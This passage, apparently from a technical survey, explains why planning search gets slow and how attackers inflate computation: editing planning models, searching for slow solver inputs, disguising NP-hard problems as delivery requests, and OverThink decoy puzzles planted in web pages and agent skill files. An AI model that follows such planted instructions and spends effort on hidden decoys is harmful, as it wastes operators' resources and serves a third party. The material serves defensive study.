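### Estimating the remaining cost

Most planners calculate a heuristic for each state they consider. A common one, the FF heuristic (named after the planner Fast Forward), solves an easier version of the task in which facts never become false, and counts the actions in that solution. Suppose a truck at the depot has to take a package from the harbour to the airport and then return. The real plan has five actions: drive to the harbour, load, drive to the airport, unload and drive back. In the easier version, the truck still counts as being at the depot after it drives away, so the heuristic leaves out the drive back and counts only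 four actions.

Calculating the heuristic can take most of the running time. Drexler and colleagues found that, among tasks that took Tyr at least six seconds on one core, this calculation accounted for 83% of the total time, while working out which actions were possible took less than 5%. In the worst case, calculating the FF heuristic involves every grounded action, so a customer who registers many new addresses slows each estimate as well as enlarging the state space.

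### What A* has to examine

A* is the standard search algorithm for optimal planning. For each state *s* it adds two numbers:

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

Here *g*(*s*) is the cost of the actions that led to *s*, and *h*(*s*) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from *s* to the goal. A* repeatedly takes the state with the lowest *f* and expands it, which means generating every state one action away. It stops when the state it takes is a goal state. If the heuristic never overestimates, the resulting plan has the lowest possible cost.

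A* has to expand every state it can reach whose *f* is below the cost of the cheapest plan. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 30, and A* has reached a state at a cost of 12 with an estimated 15 to go. A plan through this state might cost only 27, and A* can't rule that out without expanding the state. A better heuristic gives higher estimates, which leaves fewer states that A* has to expand.

Optimal planning can be slow even with a very good heuristic. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) showed this even for some very simple domains, assuming a heuristic that always gives the true remaining cost minus a small constant *c*, or zero if that would be negative. Real planners rarely have anything so accurate. For the standard test domains in which finding a cheapest plan is NP-hard, a polynomial-time heuristic this accurate would imply that P = NP.

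In one of the domains, Gripper, a robot with two arms carries *n* balls from one room to another. It can pick up a ball, put one down or move between the rooms. The number of reachable states is

*S*ₙ = 2 × (2^*n* + 2*n* × 2^(*n*−1) + *n*(*n* − 1) × 2^(*n*−2)).

The factor of 2 accounts for the two rooms the robot could be in, and the three terms are for the robot carrying no balls, one ball or two. If *n* is even and the heuristic is too low by 1, A* must expand *S*ₙ/2 − 3 states. If the heuristic is too low by 3 or more, A* must expand *S*ₙ − 2*n* − 2 states, which is nearly all of them.

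| Balls | Actions in shortest plan | Reachable states | Must expand, error 1 | Must expand, error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

The robot can carry the balls in any order, so a huge number of states lie on some shortest plan. At each of these states, the cost so far plus the true remaining cost equals the cost of the shortest plan. If the heuristic is too low by 1, *f* is also 1 below that cost, so A* must expand the state. When *n* is even, this applies to almost every state with an even number of balls in each room, counting carried balls as being in the robot's room.

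A person can immediately see that the shortest plan is to carry two balls at a time, which takes 119 actions for 40 balls. But with a heuristic error of 1, A* would have to expand about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ states to prove that this plan is the shortest, which would take 15 years at a million states per second.

Helmert and Röger proved similar results for two other domains. In one, a lift collects one passenger from each upper floor and takes them all to the bottom. With ten passengers there are 649,539 states, and A* must expand about 99% of them if its heuristic is too low by 4. In the other, the top block of a tower has to move to the bottom. With a heuristic error of 1, A* must expand 254 states for 8 blocks and 2,605,384 for 14.

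They say that similar theorems hold for logistics, the domain closest to the delivery service. Their measurements on logistics test tasks were less conclusive than those for Gripper and the lift, although the trend looked similar.

Dinh, Russell and Su (2007), in *On the Value of Good Advice*, came to a more optimistic conclusion. They studied search spaces that form a tree, in which every state has *d* successors and the shortest plan has *k* actions. If the heuristic never overestimates and is at most a fraction ε too low, A* expands no more than

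2*d*^(ε*k*) + *kN*

states, where *N* is the number of plans shorter than (1 + ε)*k*. With 10 successors, a 20-step plan and an error of 10%, the first term is only 200, while a search without a heuristic might need around 10²⁰ states. But Gripper has an enormous *N*. With 16 balls, the robot can pick them up in 16! different orders, so there are more than 20 trillion shortest plans and the bound is no help. An accurate heuristic is most useful when a task has few near-optimal plans, and tasks with many independent deliveries usually have lots of them.

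The theorem in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* covers A* and other algorithms that rely only on this kind of heuristic to limit the search. A planner that recognises the balls as interchangeable can solve Gripper quickly at any size. That shortcut wouldn't work as well for packages with different destinations.

### Unequal action costs

So far every action has counted equally. If the delivery service minimises fuel instead, a drive may use far more than loading a package, and a single error in the heuristic can add much more to the planner's time and memory use.

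Suppose the heuristic at some state is too low by *e*, and from there on A* can always choose between *b* cheap actions that cost δ each. Each cheap action adds δ to *g*. In the domains that Wilt and Ruml (2011), in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, analysed, one action can raise *h* by no more than its own cost, so *f* rises by at most 2δ per step. A* must take at least *e*/(2δ) cheap steps before *f* is high enough for it to give up on this part of the search. If every sequence of cheap actions leads to a different state, the error adds at least

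*b*^(*e*/(2δ))

states to the search.

For example, suppose the heuristic overlooks one drive that costs 20, and four actions that cost 1 each are always available. The error can then add 4¹⁰ states, about a million. If those four actions also cost 20 each, the same formula gives 4^(1/2) = 2.

Wilt and Ruml tested how differences in move cost affect A* search on the sliding-tile puzzle, in which the player moves 15 numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid with one gap. On a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, A* ran out of memory on 21 of 100 puzzles when all moves had the same cost, and on 66 when the highest move cost was 15 times the lowest.

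A planner can still have to search many states even if it settles for a suboptimal plan. On one tile puzzle, greedy search, which follows the heuristic and ignores the cost so far, expanded 881 states when every move had the same cost. It expanded 1,156,044 when each move cost the square of the tile's number.

The damage is smaller when different sequences of low-cost actions often lead to the same state, because the planner can discard the duplicates. Wilt and Ruml found that A*-like searches handled grid pathfinding well despite a wide range of action costs. The delivery service probably gets only part of this benefit. Loading the same packages in a different order leads to the same state, but there are many combinations of packages to load, and each leads to a different state.

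A customer may be able to cause all this without adding any objects or actions. If the service accepts requests such as "use as little fuel as you can", the wording of the request determines whether all actions have the same cost.

### Goals that have no plan

A planner can stop as soon as it finds an acceptable plan, but if no plan exists, it has to rule out every possibility. Some impossible goals are easy to reject. If a customer wants package 4 to be at both the harbour and the airport, the planner can reject the goal because the simplification step has already shown that these two facts can't both be true. The reachability analysis also catches goals that would be impossible even if facts never became false.

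A fuel shortage is harder to detect. Suppose the deliveries need one litre more than the trucks have. In the reachability analysis, a full tank stays full however far the truck drives, so the goal looks possible. Unless the planner can recognise the shortage some other way, it has to try routes and loading orders until it has exhausted every state the trucks can reach. If each truck can have ten fuel levels, there are also up to 1,000 times as many states as the original 138 trillion.

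Optimal planning involves the same kind of proof, because the planner has to show that no better plan exists. Helmert and Röger argue that the main difficulty is this proof rather than finding the plan. In their comparison, two of the best optimal planners of the time solved at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks within reasonable limits. FF, a satisficing planner, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

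A service that accepts any valid plan can still face this problem if customers can limit the plan's length or cost. For example, a customer could ask for a 16-ball Gripper plan with at most 46 actions, when the shortest plan has 47. If its heuristic is too low by 1, A* must go through the same 5,046,269 states before it can answer that no such plan exists.

### Running out of memory

A* normally stores every state it has generated, so that it can recognise duplicates and reconstruct the plan. For the delivery service, the position of each truck or package takes 4 bits, so a state fits in 7 bytes. Another 9 bytes might hold the cost so far and a link to the previous state. At 16 bytes per state, all 1.4 × 10¹⁴ states would take up about 2.2 petabytes, or 2.2 million gigabytes.

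A planner that stored a million new states per second would fill 16 gigabytes of memory in about 17 minutes, but would need four years to get through the whole state space. Four runs sharing that memory would fill it in just over four minutes. Memory is often the limiting factor in experiments too. Helmert and Röger could measure only tasks that fit into 3 gigabytes, and Wilt and Ruml defined a failed search as one that ran out of memory.

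Depth-first search needs far less memory because it stores only the current sequence of actions. It follows that sequence as far as it can, then backs up to the last choice and tries another action. To find an optimal plan, iterative-deepening A* (IDA*) runs a series of depth-first searches. Each one abandons any state whose *f* is above a limit, and if it finds no plan, the next search starts again with a higher limit.

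A planner that doesn't store states repeats work because it can't tell when it has seen a state before. Suppose a planner considers every way of loading some or all of ten packages onto one truck at the depot. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of loaded packages, and A* stores each one once. Depth-first search goes through every order of loading them, which makes 9,864,101 sequences. It keeps at most ten actions in memory but does nearly 10,000 times as much work. A service that replaces A* with depth-first search is therefore less likely to crash, but a hostile request can occupy it for much longer.

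## How planning inputs are made hard

An attacker who can alter a planning task can either make the plan worse or slow the computation that produces it. In a delivery task, a bad plan may send trucks on detours or keep them from delivering at all, even if the planner answers as quickly as usual. When the attacker slows the computation instead, even a perfect plan may arrive too late to use. A time limit can stop a slow run but doesn't protect against bad plans.

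### Blocking actions to spoil the plan

*Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who removes individual actions from a task. The attacker can do this without access to the planner by changing the information it has about the world. The paper mentions an artist who carried 99 phones along an empty street, which made mapping software report a traffic jam and send drivers elsewhere.

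In the first tests, which used the path-finding program D* Lite in mazes of 15 × 15 squares, one extra wall lengthened the route or blocked it completely in 66.9% of the mazes, and two walls did so in 82.7%. The routes grew by only 2.5 steps on average with one wall and 4.6 with two. The effect on the planner Fast Downward was greater. In some planning-competition domains, removing three of more than 500 actions left 70% of the tasks without any plan.

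Choosing the best actions to remove is itself NP-hard. Vie and colleagues' attacker instead solves many small tasks exhaustively, records the situations in which removing an action did the most harm, and then looks for similar situations in the larger task.

Vie and colleagues say that such changes may also increase computing time, but they measured plan cost, and the two don't have to rise together. Suppose a customer of the delivery service wants package 5 at the airport, and an attacker removes the three actions that unload it there, one for each truck. The reachability analysis finds that no remaining action can put package 5 there, so the planner rejects the goal before it starts to search. The attack stops the delivery but uses almost none of the operator's computing time. In a domain about moving data between servers, removing six actions even lowered the average plan cost, apparently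 because it pushed the planner into underexplored parts of the state space.

### Changing a model without changing its plans

*On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* (Vallati and Chrpa, 2019) examines attacks that add things to a task so that the planner takes longer to find the same plans. An operator who inspected the plans would notice nothing wrong.

Vallati and Chrpa call their attacker a "narrative ploy". Their real subject is bad modelling, because careless edits to a planning model can introduce the same flaws. Their experiments measure how much harm these flaws do, and aren't evidence that anyone has attacked a planner this way.

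The altered task must be plan equivalent to the original, meaning that every action sequence that solves one also solves the other. Producing valid plans isn't enough. For example, if the altered task let only one of three trucks carry packages, its plans would still work, but someone would soon notice that the other two were never used.

Three kinds of addition can meet this requirement:

- Useless objects. These are objects that neither the initial state nor the goal mentions, such as an eleventh package with no location. No truck can load it, because loading requires the package to be somewhere. A new address wouldn't qualify, since any truck could drive there and the task would gain new plans.
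- Actions that can never apply. Their preconditions contradict each other, for example by requiring a package to be in a truck and on the ground at the same time.
- Dead-end actions. These can happen, but the goal is out of reach afterwards. An example is a faulty unloading action that takes a package out of the truck without putting it anywhere. If every package has a destination in the goal, no plan can include this action. If package 6 has no destination, a plan could lose it harmlessly, and the two tasks would no longer be plan equivalent.

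Useless objects and inapplicable actions mainly slow grounding, because a planner can usually discard them before it searches. Dead-end actions are harder to discard. A planner that uses the FF heuristic can detect that a lost package will never reach its destination, but only after it has generated and evaluated the state in which the package is lost.

An attacker can increase the computation a dead-end action requires by merging it with another action. If the faulty unloading action also drives the truck to a new location, it has 10 × 3 × 10 × 9 = 2,700 specific instances in the delivery service, which previously had 870 actions in all.

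Vallati and Chrpa tested five planners that work in very different ways: LAMA, LPG, Madagascar, Probe and Dual-BFWS. They generated 20 random tasks in each of five competition domains and gave each run one processor core, 4 gigabytes of memory and 300 seconds. They checked every plan against the original model.

Adding useless objects usually had little effect on running time. With 10% more objects of each type, running time changed by less than 8% in 17 of the 23 combinations of planner and domain that have results. The largest increase was 56.6%, for LPG in Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches. Dual-BFWS took 48.7% longer in one domain and 6.1% less time in another. It discarded the useless objects before searching, but they still changed the order in which it explored states.

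One dead-end action did much more damage, with a median slowdown of 2.4 times across the 23 combinations. The largest effects were in Gripper, the ball-carrying domain:

| Planner | Average time on original tasks | Slowdown, dead-end action | Drop in tasks solved | Slowdown, inapplicable action | Drop in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 3.1 s | 34.4 times | 35% | 16.1 times | 20% |
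| LAMA | 29.5 s | 6.5 times | 10% | 3.5 times | 10% |
| Probe | 45.1 s | 3.5 times | 40% | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Madagascar | 7.1 s | 3.4 times | 50% | 1.3 times | 30% |
| Dual-BFWS | 57.1 s | 1.1 times | 25% | none | 20% |

The slowdown figures understate the harm because they cover only tasks the planner solved both with and without the extra action. Dual-BFWS slowed down very little on those tasks, but with the extra action it failed on a quarter of the tasks it had solved before.

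In the other domains, the planners detected and removed inapplicable actions with little overhead. In Gripper, most of them failed to detect that a ball cannot be both in a room and in the robot's hand. Madagascar did remove the action, but used a lot of extra time and memory.

The number of added actions does not reliably predict how much a planner slows down. In the Spanner domain, LAMA had 6.4 times as many actions to consider but took only 1.4 times as long. The slowdown also depends on the design of the added action. Vallati and Chrpa merged each dead-end action with another action and put it at the top of the file, where earlier research suggested that planners would consider it more often. When they used a simpler version in the Barman domain, LPG slowed down by a factor of 2.3 instead of 6.4.

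They didn't test portfolios, which run several planners on the same task, but guessed that a portfolio would slow down about as much as its planners do.

A 34-fold slowdown is small compared with the factor of over 3,250 for Perl's hash tables, and the attacker needs permission to edit the model. For the delivery service, the attacker would have to be a partner company rather than an ordinary customer. But all customers share the same action descriptions, so one bad action slows everyone's requests until somebody finds it, even if the attacker sends no requests himself.

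### Searching for slow inputs

An attacker who can't edit the model can still try many valid requests on his own computer and keep the slowest. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, automated this kind of search. They wanted to give researchers better test inputs, but their method would suit an attacker equally well. It repeats four steps:

1. An optimiser, which is a program that looks for the best-scoring set of numbers, proposes a list of numbers.
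2. A decoder turns the list into an input of a fixed size.
3. The solver runs on this input, and the program measures how much processor time it takes.
4. The optimiser receives that time as the score and uses it to choose the next list.

The optimiser needs no information about how the solver works. Fravel and colleagues start with inputs small enough that the solver takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on a random one, so they can run tens of thousands of trials. They also cap the time for each trial, because trials get slower as the search finds harder inputs.

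They tried this on four NP-hard problems. For satisfiability, the inputs had 200 variables and up to 1,000 clauses, and the score was the time of the fastest of three solvers, so a formula could score well only by slowing all three. For scheduling, ten jobs had to pass through five machines in a fixed order, and the input was 50 durations between 1 and 100. IBM's commercial solver CP Optimizer had to find the schedule that finished soonest and prove that no other was better. The other two problems were finding the shortest round trip through 20 cities (the travelling salesperson problem) and deciding whether a network of 20 points has a round trip that visits each point once (the Hamiltonian cycle problem).

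| Problem | Slowest input from guided search | Slowest input from random search |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, fastest of three solvers | 12.0 s | 0.47 s |
| Scheduling | 238.6 s | 4.5 s |
| Travelling salesperson | 7.99 s | 0.79 s |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 0.48 s | 0.28 s |

Guided search found slower inputs than random search did, even though random search had at least as many tries as a guided run in each case. For satisfiability, guided search found a formula 26 times slower than the slowest random one. For scheduling, where random search had 100,000 tries, twice as many as each guided run, guided search found an input 53 times slower than the slowest random one.

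The amplification factor is higher than these ratios imply. An input of fifty small numbers occupied a commercial solver for four minutes, while a typical random schedule took 0.13 seconds, so the factor is about 1,800.

Some solvers make random choices as they run, so an input found by search may be slow only for the choices made during that search. One travelling salesperson input took 9.97 seconds with the random seeds used in the search but only 1.31 seconds with new ones. An attacker usually can't control the victim's seeds, so he would have to test inputs on new seeds. The travelling salesperson and Hamiltonian cycle times in the table come from new seeds. The scheduling input also stayed slow on new seeds, taking 235.3 seconds.

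In optimal planning, a solver may spend much of its time proving that an answer is optimal rather than finding it. For the travelling salesperson input in the table, a simple method that repeatedly swaps parts of the route came within 1% of the shortest route in 262 of 300 attempts. Fravel and colleagues suggest that having many routes of nearly equal length prolongs the proof, but they haven't established this. A second slow input had few such routes, so there is more than one way to slow the same solver.

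### What the search costs an attacker

The four studies used about 184,000 processor hours in total, mostly to test the method itself. The procedure that Fravel and colleagues recommend takes a few hundred to a few thousand processor hours per problem. The work divides easily between machines, so an attacker with enough of them could finish in days. If a rented processor core costs 3 cents an hour, 1,000 hours cost 30 dollars.

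At first, the attack takes more computing time from the attacker than from the service. He would have to keep four solvers busy without a break for just over ten days before the service lost the 1,000 hours of processor time he had used. But he can do his computing in advance and, as with the colliding strings for Perl, use the result many times.

The results for these four problems may not carry over to planning. Fravel and colleagues didn't test any planners, and they leave open whether the search is practical for larger inputs, where every trial takes longer. An attacker can also use only inputs that the service accepts. The researchers' search could freely choose all 190 distances between 20 cities, whereas a customer of the delivery service can choose addresses but not the distances between them.

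### Whether a hard input also slows other solvers

Fravel and colleagues define an input's hardness as the time a particular solver takes on it. They point out that no input is hard in itself, since for any single input there is some program that simply stores the answer. An attack may fail if the attacker tested the request on one solver and the service uses another.

In their scheduling experiments, inputs that were hard for one solver were sometimes, but not always, hard for another. With six jobs and four machines, an input that took Google's solver CP-SAT 18.2 seconds took CP Optimizer only 0.33 seconds. With eight jobs, an input found by attacking CP Optimizer took it 7.24 seconds, while CP-SAT had not finished after 60 seconds. On the ten-job input from the table, CP-SAT found a workable schedule but had not proved it optimal after 600 seconds.

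The satisfiability results show how a portfolio of solvers can help. One formula in the comparison encodes the claim that 12 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 11. Two of the three solvers failed to refute it within 60 seconds. The third, which starts by looking for interchangeable parts of the formula, refuted it in 0.009 seconds. The 12-second formula from the guided search had no such parts to exploit and slowed all three solvers, but a fourth solver, march, works differently and solved it in 0.63 seconds.

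An attacker can respond by searching for a formula that is slow on every solver in the larger group. When Fravel and colleagues included march among four solvers, the search found a formula that took at least 1.36 seconds on each, over 130 times as long as a typical formula. That is much less than 12 seconds, so the added variety reduced the damage. However, an operator who runs four solvers side by side and takes the first answer uses four processor cores for every request, including the easy ones.

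There is also some evidence that tasks made hard for one planner are hard for others. *NeSIG* (2023) describes a machine-learning system that learns to generate hard planning tasks, trained against a version of LAMA that stops at the first plan it finds. Its tasks were also harder for two optimal planners (A* with the LM-cut heuristic, and the portfolio Fast Downward Stone Soup) than tasks from hand-written generators. This held in all three domains and at every size tested. For one size of logistics task, the learned tasks were three times as difficult for A* as the hand-written generator's.

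Keeping the choice of planner secret or switching to another planner is therefore unreliable protection. Some hostile requests would stop working, but others would do more harm.

### The boundary between solvable and unsolvable tasks

Guided search doesn't use knowledge of why an input is hard, and experts who have that knowledge can make harder inputs. Fravel and colleagues compared the satisfiability formulas from their search with 498 formulas of similar size from past solver competitions. Their two best formulas were harder than 78% of these. Every competition formula that was at least as hard came from one of seven families that people had designed by hand or built with special generators. An attacker could use this kind of knowledge to narrow the search or skip it.

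One widely studied source of hard inputs is the phase transition, a narrow range in which random problems switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. In 3-SAT, it lies near 4.27 clauses per variable, and solvers take the longest near that ratio. With far fewer clauses, a solver can easily satisfy them all, and with far more, it quickly reaches a contradiction.

Random planning tasks have a similar boundary, which depends on the number of actions per fact. Bylander (1996), in *A probabilistic analysis of propositional STRIPS planning*, found that tasks with few actions almost never have a plan and tasks with many almost always do. Simple methods are enough away from the boundary. If the goal includes a condition that no action can produce, the task has no plan. If there are plenty of actions, a program can reach the goal by repeatedly choosing one that brings it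 closer, without backtracking. Both methods fail near the boundary, so his study couldn't show how hard those tasks are for a real planner.

In *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, Rintanen (2004) tested three planners. His main experiments used tasks with 20 facts in which each action had three preconditions and two effects, and the goal was to reverse every fact. To exclude the most obviously unsolvable tasks, he made sure that each fact had at least one action that made it true and another that made it false. The solvable tasks were hardest at about 2 to 2.5 actions per fact, rather than at the ratio where half of all tasks had a plan.

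A task with 20 facts has only about a million states, and a planner that explored them exhaustively needed two minutes at most. Given ten minutes, LPG still failed to solve about 10% of the solvable tasks near the boundary. FF solved nearly all of the 20-fact tasks, but at most 4.3% of the hardest ones with 40 facts. Rintanen's third planner, which used a SAT solver, did best. He suggests that when the heuristic gives poor guidance, planners like FF have to list states one by one, whereas a SAT solver can rule out many at once.

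Even that planner had a few very slow runs. Its median time was at most 0.2 seconds, but one task took 1,460 seconds, over 7,000 times as long. An operator who looked only at typical times would miss these runs. An attacker could generate thousands of tasks near the boundary and keep the slowest. Because running times vary so much, the size of a task alone is not a good predictor of how long it will take.

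An input at the boundary isn't always hard. *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* notes that random 2-SAT (two terms per clause) and the Hamiltonian cycle problem both have a proven boundary, but that their instances have turned out to be easy. Being close to the boundary also doesn't account for all of an input's difficulty. One of Fravel and colleagues' two hardest formulas had 4.4 clauses per variable, close to the boundary, but took about 12 times as long as a random formula they measured there.

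Random tasks are also unlike anything a delivery company would receive, and only someone who can write action descriptions could submit one. An ordinary customer may still be able to approach such a boundary by requesting deliveries that need almost exactly as much fuel as the trucks have.

### Disguising a known hard problem as a delivery

A customer can also write a well-known hard problem as a planning request. The earlier proofs did this with Turing machines and SAT formulas, which don't look like delivery requests, but other hard problems look more like ordinary ones.

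Suppose the service lets customers say that two packages must not share a truck, perhaps because they contain chemicals that would react. If each of the three trucks makes a single trip, the planner has to divide the packages among the trucks so that no forbidden pair travels together. This is graph colouring, a standard NP-complete problem in which each point in a network is given one of three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. The packages are the points, the forbidden pairs are the links and the trucks are the colours. With 40 packages there are 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion, ways to divide them.

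Every sentence in such a request would be reasonable. Attackers use a related disguise when they make a language model reason for longer by planting puzzles in text it will read.

In *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions*, Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues (2014) measured how planners perform on problems disguised in this way. They turned graph colouring into scheduling tasks, in which jobs that need the same equipment can't share a time slot. They also turned the Hamiltonian path problem into navigation tasks, in which a vehicle must visit every location exactly once along the available roads.

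The navigation tasks have one action per location. Its preconditions are that the vehicle hasn't yet been there and that a road leads there from its current position. A plan for *n* locations therefore always has exactly *n* actions. The tests are near the phase transition, which for 40 locations is at about five roads per location.

The hard tasks had as few as 10 to 40 specific actions, while ordinary benchmark tasks have thousands or tens of thousands. Even so, median running time grew exponentially with the number of locations or jobs for every planner tested. The finding that random Hamiltonian cycle problems are easy doesn't cover general planners, which may lack the methods that make the problem easy.

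The heuristic does little to guide FF's search on the navigation tasks. After *m* visits, every state from which the vehicle can still finish is exactly *n* − *m* actions from the goal, so the heuristic gives these states the same estimate and can't rank them. It can only rule out some of the states from which the vehicle can no longer finish.

The best planner depended on the disguise. FF and LPG did best on navigation, while M, which uses a SAT solver, did far better than the others on scheduling. M can put jobs that don't conflict in the same step, so it can search for much shorter plans than FF, which always places actions one after another. In the fitted exponential curves for scheduling, the growth rate per job was 1.11 for FF and 0.1 for M. An attacker who knows which planner the service uses can choose the disguise that planner handles worst.

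Even on the smallest navigation tasks, which other planners solved in a fraction of a second, LAMA spent about 30 seconds on preparation before it started searching. A limit on search time alone would not prevent this delay.

Rieffel and colleagues also included tasks that have no plan, which the standard benchmarks of the time left out. These tasks accounted for much of the running time in the scheduling set. When the researchers counted only solvable tasks, the median running time fell about tenfold for M, a thousandfold for FF and a hundred-thousandfold for LPG. LPG works by repairing a flawed plan, so it can't prove that no plan exists, and it switches to FF's method only after a long time without success. On the navigation tasks, leaving out the unsolvable ones reduced the medians by a factor of ten at most. An attacker who disguises a colouring problem as a delivery request would therefore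 do best to forbid just enough pairs of packages from sharing a truck that three trucks can't carry them all.

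## Requests that make a language model reason too long

A hybrid agent uses a language model to turn a user's sentence into a planning task and a solver to search for the plan, so it has all the solver's weaknesses. A language model that plans by itself has another weakness because it can use thousands of reasoning tokens on a puzzle unrelated to the user's request.

### From a sentence to a solver

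Suppose a customer of the delivery service writes, "Take packages 1 to 20 to the airport, never put packages 4 and 7 in the same truck, and use as little fuel as you can." The language model translates each part of the sentence into a different part of the planning task:

| Words in the request | Part of the planning task | Effect on the solver |
|---|---|---|
| "packages 1 to 20" | 20 objects | Each package multiplies the number of states by 13 |
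| "to the airport" | 20 goal conditions | A plan has to meet all of them |
| "never put packages 4 and 7 in the same truck" | An extra precondition for loading either package | With enough forbidden pairs, the task becomes graph colouring |
| "as little fuel as you can" | A cost for each drive, and a demand for the cheapest plan | The solver has to prove that no cheaper plan exists |

A short sentence can also describe a very large task. The twelve-word request "Send each of our 200 products to each of our 10 shops" requires delivering 2,000 packages. With three trucks and ten locations, the task has 120,000 possible loading and unloading actions and more than 10²²³⁰ states. Limiting message length therefore does little to limit the size of the task.

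If the language model writes out all 2,000 packages itself, the operator will see a jump in token use. But if the model writes a short description that an ordinary program expands, the request appears to need no more computation than any other until the solver starts.

Mistakes in translation can cause the same problem without an attacker. If the model misreads how much fuel the trucks have, an ordinary request may become a task with no plan, and the solver may search every reachable state before it can report that no plan exists.

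### What a reasoning model spends

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model, so time and energy grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Providers charge for reasoning tokens even when they hide them from the user. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) gives prices of $10 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, so 10,000 reasoning tokens cost 10 or 50 cents. Many users pay a flat subscription or nothing at all, so the service must cover any cost beyond what they pay.

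The number of tokens depends on how the model approaches a problem, and this can differ greatly from how hard the problem is for people or for a conventional program. Kumar and colleagues gave several kinds of problem to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and counted the reasoning tokens:

| Problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
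| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (puzzles about patterns in grids) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning questions) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |

Language models used more tokens on average on Sudoku puzzles and Markov decision processes than on olympiad problems that most mathematics students cannot solve. Yet a conventional program solves an ordinary Sudoku in a fraction of a second. A Markov decision process describes choices whose results are partly random, and a program can compute the best choices in polynomial time.

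Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that some problems use more tokens because reasoning models backtrack when they find a mistake. In a Sudoku, a model can check every digit against its row, column and box, and it goes back to try something else whenever it finds a conflict. If it can't tell whether a step in a difficult proof is right, nothing prompts it to go back. The problems that use the most tokens would then be long ones with many small steps that are easy to check. But the problems they compared differ in many other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that checkability is the cause.

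### A puzzle planted in a web page

Kumar and colleagues built on this finding with OverThink, an attack that reaches a model through material it reads while answering someone else's question. The attacker edits a web page to add a decoy puzzle and an instruction that gives the model some reason to solve it. When a user's question leads the model to the page, the model works on the puzzle in its reasoning and then gives the user a normal answer. The service pays for the extra tokens.

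If *R*(*q*, *z*) is the number of reasoning tokens for question *q* and page *z*, the attacker wants an altered page *z*\* for which

*R*(*q*, *z*\*) ≫ *R*(*q*, *z*),

while the answer stays about the same.

In the largest test, Kumar and colleagues put a general decoy, a small Markov decision process, into the material for 350 questions and tried it on nine models. The questions came from FreshQA (general facts), SQuAD (short passages from Wikipedia) and MuSR (long stories that require several steps of reasoning). The results for o1 were:

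| Questions | Tokens without decoy | Tokens with decoy | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 |

The factor of 46 for SQuAD is the highest in the study because those questions normally need so little reasoning. The decoy added a similar number of tokens to every type of question, between 6,400 and 7,300. The added tokens are therefore a better guide to an operator's losses than the factor.

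Some models were much less affected. On the MuSR stories, DeepSeek-R1 used at most about twice as many tokens as usual. Accuracy usually rose or fell by a few points, although Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries.

Tailoring the decoy puzzle makes models reason longer. When Kumar and colleagues refined the puzzle and tied it to the page's subject, GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA questions rose from 560 to 15,500 tokens, a factor of 27.7. Its accuracy stayed at 86%, but some answers contained traces of the decoy. An attacker can refine the puzzle on one model and use it against another. Decoys developed on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold, slightly more than decoys developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

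Newer models used more tokens under attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5, released seven months later, both used about 560 tokens on an ordinary FreshQA question. With the decoy, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Among Anthropic's models, the count under attack rose from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 to 3,900 for Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in files that coding agents read. The most effective place was a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a certain kind of job. Reasoning tokens rose 2.8-fold for Claude Code, 4.3-fold for Codex and 12.7-fold for OpenCode, and all the programs the agents wrote still passed their tests. The agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoy puzzle, which the reasoning token counts leave out. Claude Code's non-reasoning output grew from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens.

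### Defences tested against OverThink

Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard) let every decoy through. They check for forbidden content or attempts to override the model's rules, and a mathematics puzzle contains neither.

Kumar and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o, remove irrelevant text before the reasoning model saw it. When the decoys were written into the text, this filtering brought token use back to normal, but it also removed facts the model needed. Accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). With the general decoy, token use stayed about six times as high as normal and none of the answers were right.

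Paraphrasing the text worked better. Token use fell below normal for the general decoy and to 1.5 times normal for the woven one, with accuracy at 50% and 40% respectively. The paper describes the defences it tested as largely ineffective, but its figures show that paraphrasing prevented most of the extra reasoning. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and an operator would have to accept that loss on pages without a decoy too, since he doesn't know which ones contain one.

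### Refining the text automatically

Most of these attacks refine their text with the same kind of search that Fravel and colleagues used to find slow solver inputs. A language model often proposes the candidates, and the score depends on the length of the response instead of processor time.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *POT*, use a score that also rewards an unchanged answer:

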